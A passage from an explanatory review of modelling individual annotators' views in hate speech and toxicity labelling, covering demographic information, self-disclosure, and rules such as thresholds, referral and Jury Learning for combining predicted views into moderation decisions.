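Annotators who often disagree with the others can also be harder to predict for a purely statistical reason. Suppose most annotators in a dataset call 10% of posts hateful and one calls 40% hateful. That annotator will usually disagree more with the others and is also harder to predict, even for a model given each annotator's exact rate. Always predicting 10% for a typical annotator gives an average squared error of 0.09, while always predicting 40% for the unusual one gives 0.24. A fairer comparison would measure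 how much a model improves on always predicting each annotator's own average.

Yung and colleagues divided their workers into three groups according to how closely their labels followed the majority. The annotator-vector model did worse on the group that agreed least than on the group that agreed most. Its F1 scores for these two groups were 0.68 and 0.76 with 5 categories, and 0.14 and 0.24 with 17.

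The model did well on two workers who strongly favoured particular kinds of connection, but badly on two others who often chose "no relation". The researchers read those items and found that these workers tended to choose "no relation" when a passage was ambiguous or hard to interpret, so the label reflected their uncertainty more than an opinion about the text. If T1 consistently objects to a certain kind of insult and has labelled enough examples, a model has a reasonable chance of learning this, but if T1 says "hateful" whenever a post is confusing, the model has to predict which posts will confuse T1.

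Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is sensible for a prescriptive project, but it would partly defeat the purpose of a descriptive one, where the average error could fall simply because people like T1 had stopped giving their own views.

They also infer that people can withhold labels for privacy without getting much worse predictions. Yung and colleagues' results seem to support this, since their model did equally well on workers averaging 93 training labels and workers averaging 540. But both studies compare different people. The number of labels does matter when it is very low, since Opt-ICL had higher error with only one earlier label.

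### The dispute over demographic information

If a model has too few labels from T1, labels from similar people might help, such as those from T2, who also belongs to the targeted group. Studies have found conflicting results on whether this works.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States, about 22 per person. They started with a model with a separate output layer for each annotator and added layers shared by members of a group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled people between the groups while keeping the groups' relative sizes the same.

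The model with real groups did not perform significantly better than the original model or the model with shuffled groups. For women, for example, the F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. The scores for non-binary annotators varied too much to interpret, because there were only 23 such annotators.

The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would call a post toxic. With thousands of annotators, this difference would be clear. Yet someone who guessed each person's answer from their group would be right only 60% of the time.

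This experiment tests whether group membership helps a model that already has some of a person's labels. The researchers note that their data cover toxicity in general, and they expect an annotator's group to matter more for posts that target that group. Post 2 would be an example.

In *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers tested Llama 3 8B on annotators who were not in its training data. They combined five datasets, which cover intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment and contain 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They trained the model on the text alone, or on the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary annotator ID, or both.

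When the test annotators had also appeared in training, their demographic details helped a little and their IDs helped much more. Adding the details to the ID made no substantial difference. Neither helped with new annotators. The small gain from demographic details came mainly from annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her just as an ID would, and the model can learn how she labels without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

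Other researchers do report gains from group information. A 2022 system by Gordon and colleagues, which predicts individual annotators' labels from their IDs and demographics, did better with it. But Orlikowski and colleagues point out that the system was compared with a model that predicts aggregated labels, so the result doesn't show whether group information helps once individual labels are available. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a network built around demographic structure, and Xu and Jurgens list it among the designs that improve generalisation and fairness.

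In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) try to reconcile the findings. They divided a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 different ways, always with new annotators in the test set. Demographic information helped most when annotators largely agreed on the training items but disagreed on the test items. More training data also helped, as did having the same combinations of characteristics in both sets. In their most favourable example, AUC rose from 64.7% to 66.0%. It didn't rise when they shuffled the demographic profiles, so the profiles carried some information.

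Their own model starts from a prediction based on the text and adjusts it for demographics mainly when that prediction is uncertain. On the main hate speech test, which again had only new annotators, demographic information changed the trained models' AUC by −0.1 to +0.6 percentage points. The gains were larger on a smaller dataset of offensiveness ratings, where their best model's score rose from 71.6% to 75.7%. Orlikowski and colleagues used offensiveness ratings from the same collection but found no benefit for new annotators. The two teams prepared and scored the data differently, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

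Cai and Zafarani tested three language models on two datasets without fine-tuning them, and adding an annotator's demographics to the prompt lowered the AUC in five of six cases. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also reports that listing more attributes can reduce a language model's agreement with human annotators.

These results don't rule out real differences between groups. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that members of a targeted group and outsiders gave significantly different toxicity ratings to the same kind of content. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A model built on the assumption that targeted groups always give higher ratings would predict the wrong direction of difference for most of these groups.

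### What people write about themselves

People reveal much more about themselves than their age or gender. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers treated 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters as labels and tried to predict them from the commenters' other posts on the forum.

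| Information about the commenter | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| All their other comments | 65.9% | 55.9 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the new conflict | 71.4% | 62.6 |
| Up to five similar comments that mention demographics | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Up to five similar comments that express attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Up to five similar comments about experiences | 66.7% | 56.1 |
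| Up to five similar comments about relationships | 67.8% | 56.0 |

About 70% of the verdicts cleared the person who asked, so a program that always cleared the asker would be almost as accurate as the best model. F1 is more informative here because that program's F1 would be only about 41.

Demographic statements had the highest F1 of the four kinds of disclosure, which supports researchers who consider them useful. But using the five most similar comments, without any filter, worked better, and three-quarters of those comments didn't fit any of the four kinds. People's comments about similar conflicts seem to predict their judgements better than their descriptions of themselves. The researchers identified disclosures by matching phrases such as "I think", which also picked up comments that revealed very little, so better filters might narrow the gap.

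For T1, this suggests collecting labels or comments on posts like post 2 before collecting a longer demographic profile. T1 would also have to give a platform much more personal writing.

### What this means for minority views

Vitsakis and colleagues want to amplify minority views, but this only works if the model predicts those views correctly. Suppose it wrongly predicts that T1 would find a new post harmless. If a moderator then gave T1's predicted vote double weight, the error would also get double weight, and T1 would be worse off than if everyone's predicted votes had counted equally.

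Even so, the majority vote is not a better choice for T1. With 5 categories, Yung and colleagues' annotator-vector model correctly predicted 81% of the labels from the workers who agreed least with the majority, while the majority-vote model correctly predicted 44% of the labels across all workers. The annotator-vector model was less accurate for these dissenters than for other workers, but it was very probably much more accurate for them than the majority-vote model.

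With 17 categories, that advantage disappeared. The annotator-vector model got 25% of the dissenters' labels right, slightly less than the 28% that the majority-vote model got right for workers in general. A fair comparison would test both models on the same dissenters, ideally only those who give the same answers when asked again. None of these experiments reports that comparison, so the claim that strong perspectivism protects minority views in a model's predictions remains largely untested.

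The minorities in these results are also minorities of opinion. Lowmanstone and colleagues used no demographic information, so their dissenters could include T1, an annotator who despises the targeted group, and someone who misunderstood the instructions. Their finding doesn't show that models predict disadvantaged social groups badly. A model may easily predict an annotator from such a group who usually agrees with the others, and the dissenters it predicts badly may include members of the largest group.

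Demographic information can't yet reliably fill the gap. Xu and Jurgens warn that when a model has few labels from a small group, its predictions for that group may reflect stereotypes. The risk is greatest for people who have never labelled anything, because they have no labels to check the stereotype against. Posts that T1 has already labelled need no prediction, because the label is stored. On a new post, a moderator may see the prediction "T1: not hateful" and assume that the targeted group was consulted, although nobody asked T1.

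## Acting on several predicted views

A model can predict five views of post 2, but a platform can only remove the post or leave it up. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that real models do worse on dissenters. Even with perfect predictions, a moderator would know exactly who objects but would still have to decide whether to remove the post.

### Is it only a later vote?

A sceptic could say that strong perspectivists still take a majority vote, only later than everyone else. A majority of the five predicted labels leaves post 2 up, as a gold standard would have done, so T1 and T2 have gained nothing. In 2021, Cabitza and colleagues listed as an open question whether developers could keep many labels in the data and reduce them only at prediction time.

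The sceptic is right if the platform always finishes with an equal vote, but the platform can choose a different rule after the model has made its predictions. With stored predictions, it can switch from a majority to a 40% threshold by changing one number, whereas with a gold standard it would have to relabel the data and retrain the model. It can also apply different rules in different places, so a support group for the targeted community might remove post 2 while a forum for political argument leaves it up. The moderator can also see whose view the decision overrides. Xu and Jurgens call pooling viewpoints a normative choice, not a purely technical one, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* argues that people can contest an explicit rule more easily than a default majority vote.

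Waiting until after prediction to decide how to combine views doesn't automatically make that decision visible, though. A threshold in a configuration file is no more public than a vote taken in a spreadsheet, and a team that aggregates labels before training could also publish its rule.

Soft labels also provide much of this flexibility, since they are enough for a rule that only counts objections. Separate predictions matter for the decision itself when the rule depends on who objects.

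### Showing the views, referring the post or filtering it

One option is to show the disagreement to whoever has to decide. Khurana and colleagues describe models that give the distribution of views, summarise the reasonable ones, or steer the answer towards the user's own view. For post 2, "both members of the targeted group object and the three outsiders don't" is much more useful to a moderator than "40% object". One answer is enough for post 1 because everyone agrees.

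A platform can also decide the easy cases automatically and refer divided ones to a person. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, score disagreement as

d = 1 − 2 |s − 0.5|

where s is the share of annotators who call a comment toxic. Posts 2 and 3 score 0.8, and posts 1 and 4 score 0. Their model predicts this score along with the toxicity label. The system refers a comment if it can't confidently rule out either label, or if the predicted disagreement is above a threshold that moderators can adjust.

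The threshold determines how many comments moderators have to review. A comment scores 0.4 when one annotator in five disagrees with the rest, and most comments in the researchers' data scored higher than that. The researchers had kept only comments with at least ten annotators, which were toxic far more often than the full collection (39% against 8%). A typical platform would probably refer a smaller share of its comments, but a low threshold could still give its moderators more than they can review.

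Referral is practical with many existing datasets. *Venire* (2024), which presents a panel review system for community moderators, points out that a model needs several labels per item, but not annotator IDs, to learn to predict disagreement. The drawback is that a single moderator then decides. Villate-Castillo and colleagues think this is right, because moderators know the platform's policies best. But the disagreement score doesn't show who objects, so it won't help a moderator who misses the insult in post 2.

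Filtering for each user avoids the vote, so nobody is outvoted and the sceptic's objection fails here. The platform hides post 2 from T1 and T2, and post 3 from T1 and O3. But T1's filter doesn't stop other people from reading the insult and acting on it, and the post's author keeps most of the audience. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* also warns that personalisation can cause harm, such as by supporting misinformation that a user already believes. Someone still has to decide where personalisation is appropriate.

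### Counting objections, or asking who objects

If the platform removes any post that at least 40% of annotators object to, it will remove posts 2 and 3. This rule protects a minority without anyone having to record who belongs to it.

However, the 40% threshold protects only minorities who want something removed. Suppose a member of the targeted group uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly post. The three outsiders call it hateful, but T1 and T2 don't. The majority vote and the 40% threshold both remove the post, against the wishes of the people it supposedly insults. *ModelCitizens* found disagreement in this direction for several groups.

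Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, focus on the views of the group a text targets, because they argue that its members have the most at stake and probably the most relevant experience. One part of their system predicts which group that is. The other predicts how each annotator would rate the text from 0 to 4, using the annotator's demographics and answers to a survey about their online experiences. The system can then flag texts on which the targeted group's predicted ratings differ from the majority's.

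For the targeted group's average rating, the mean error was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. This is a clear improvement, but the error is still large if the platform has to distinguish a rating of 0 from a rating of 1. Identifying the targeted group was also difficult, and a wrong identification gives the extra weight to the wrong people. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the system identified the groups exactly for 58 and at least partly for 81.

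Some texts don't have one obvious group to consult. For example, a post claiming that members of one group attack members of another could harm both. The target groups in the results also include racists, so a platform that gave extra weight to the views of whoever a post targets would need to exclude some targets to avoid giving racists' views extra weight on posts that condemn them.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein suggest using the flags to decide which texts need more labels from a community, or which decisions to hand over to it, rather than letting predictions replace people. For post 2, that would mean asking members of the targeted group.

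A platform can also give the targeted group a fixed number of seats on a panel. Suppose the group has three seats and everyone else shares two, each seat's vote is its group's average, and the platform removes any post that gets more than half of the five votes. Post 2 gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3 votes. Post 3 gets 3 × ½ + 2 × ⅓, or about 2.2, so the platform removes only post 2.

| Rule | Post 2 | Post 3 | What the model must predict |
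|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all five | 2 of 5: leave up | 2 of 5: leave up | Majority label |
| Remove if at least 40% object | 40%: remove | 40%: remove | Soft label |
| Refer if disagreement is above 0.5 | 0.8: refer | 0.8: refer | Soft label |
| Filter for each user | Hide from T1 and T2 | Hide from T1 and O3 | Each user's label |
| Three seats for the targeted group, two for others | 3 of 5: remove | About 2.2 of 5: leave up | Soft label for each group |

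The panel also leaves the friendly post up, since it gets only two votes for removal. A team can't apply this rule with a single soft label per post, because posts 2 and 3 have the same soft label. A separate soft label for each group would be enough, so the rule doesn't require a prediction for every annotator. The team could also build the panel's weights into the labels before training, but it would then need to train a new model for every new panel.

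### Jury Learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the operator choose the panel. Munir and colleagues list their method among the alternatives to majority voting. It works as follows:

1. The operator describes who should fill each of, say, twelve seats, for example "a Black woman" or "a conservative".
2. The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new comment.
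3. The system randomly draws annotators who fit the seats and averages their predicted ratings. (For yes-or-no labels, it takes a majority vote.)
4. It repeats the draw to form 100 juries and gives the median jury's result as the verdict. It also reports how many juries would have decided otherwise.

The system would not fill three seats for the targeted group, which has only two annotators. If it could seat the same person twice, every jury would vote three to two to remove post 2. On post 3, three juries in eight would vote for removal, and the median jury would leave the post up. Averaging by group gave the same decisions but did not show how close the vote on post 3 was.

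The system can also search for the smallest change to the panel that would reverse a verdict. Moving one seat from the targeted group to the outsiders would reverse the verdict on post 2. No change would reverse the verdict on post 3, because under the group-average rule even a panel with all five seats for the targeted group produces only 2.5 votes, a tie.

Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, the same collection that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used. The model's average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. Without annotator IDs, the overall error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals and not just their groups.

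The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design twelve-person juries for an imaginary platform. In the sixteen usable juries, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments where the decision was reversed, and 37.2% of the time on the rest.

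The choice of jury doesn't explain all of these reversals. The ordinary classifier was a different model, and it was less accurate even at predicting the average rating of ten annotators (an error of 0.41 against 0.27). Some decisions would therefore have changed even if the jury had matched the dataset's annotators. Divisive comments also tend to lie near the cut-off, where almost any change of model can reverse the decision. A better control would run the same model with a jury that had the same makeup as the dataset's annotators. The experiment also didn't test whether the moderators or their communities preferred the new decisions.

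### What voting theory adds

Voting theorists have long studied how to combine conflicting views. Cabitza and colleagues recommend computational social choice, the part of the field that deals with algorithms, especially when annotators rank labels or report their confidence.

Kenneth May's 1952 theorem shows that with two options, majority rule is the only decision rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Any other rule therefore gives up at least one of these properties. The 40% threshold doesn't treat the options alike, since two votes to remove a post defeat three to keep it. The panel gives up equal treatment of voters, because its decision on post 2 changes if T2 and O3 swap labels, which gives the post the same labels as post 3.

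Treating voters differently needs a justification, for example that the targeted group knows more or has more to lose. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Everyone's view matters when a community sets its norms, but labeling scans requires medical training. Post 2 is a hard case because it raises a question about community norms, and some people may well be experts on that question.

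With three options, majorities can go in circles. Suppose a platform can remove a post, put a warning on it or leave it alone, and three users rank these options differently:

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remove | Warn | Leave |
| B | Warn | Leave | Remove |
| C | Leave | Remove | Warn |

User C dislikes warnings and would rather the platform remove the post than add one. Two of the three users prefer removing to warning, two prefer warning to leaving, and two prefer leaving to removing. Whichever option the platform chooses, a majority would prefer another. Arrow's theorem generalises the problem, showing that no method of combining rankings of three or more options always meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

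Averaging ratings, as Jury Learning does for toxicity, lets strong feelings count for more. Jury Learning treats an average of 1 or more as toxic. If four of twelve jurors rate a comment 3 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is 1, so the comment counts as toxic although two-thirds of the jury saw nothing wrong. Averaging may be a good way to protect people who are badly hurt, but it also gives more influence to anyone who habitually uses the top of the scale.

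A more basic problem with treating labels as votes is that they don't record what annotators think the platform should do. T1 said that post 2 is hateful, but might want it to stay up so that people can answer it. To find out what people want done with a post, the platform has to ask them.

### Who chooses the panel

An operator who can give seats to the targeted group can also give them to people who despise it. The sixth annotator from earlier considers post 1 harmless. In an equal vote of all six annotators, post 1 comes down by five to one, but if the operator gives three of five seats to people like the sixth annotator, it stays up by three to two. Gordon and colleagues accept this risk and write that if an operator selects racist jurors, "the resulting model will be racist".

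Well-meaning operators can also choose jurors badly. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein worry that an operator may not recognise whom a text targets, or may choose jurors who share the operator's opinion. Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury depending on the subject, and give the example of adding six women for a tweet with the hashtag #metoo. A rule like this would miss coded insults, which have no such hashtag, even though the targeted group's knowledge matters most for those posts.

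A late rule is risky here too, because it is easy to change. If operators can try several panels on post 2 before deciding, they can choose a panel that gives the verdict they want and present that verdict as the jury's. Fixing the panels for each kind of post in advance and recording every change would be safer.

Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try out alternatives. They compare this to a procedure in American courts that lets a party challenge the exclusion of a juror on improper grounds. In one of their scenarios, the founder of a social network invites community members to test different juries and agree on one. This seems fairer than leaving the choice to the founder, provided that the members include people the posts target and that a majority can't vote those people off the jury.

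Whoever deploys the classifier, not the jurors, is responsible for its verdicts, even when the panel is published. Gordon and colleagues insist on this and warn that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position and to escape blame. The "jurors" are people who once rated some comments, and they may never learn that a model is predicting their votes. They also can't deliberate, as members of a real jury would. If T1 could explain the insult in post 2 to O1, O1 might change sides, but we can't tell whether that would happen from a model that predicts each label separately.
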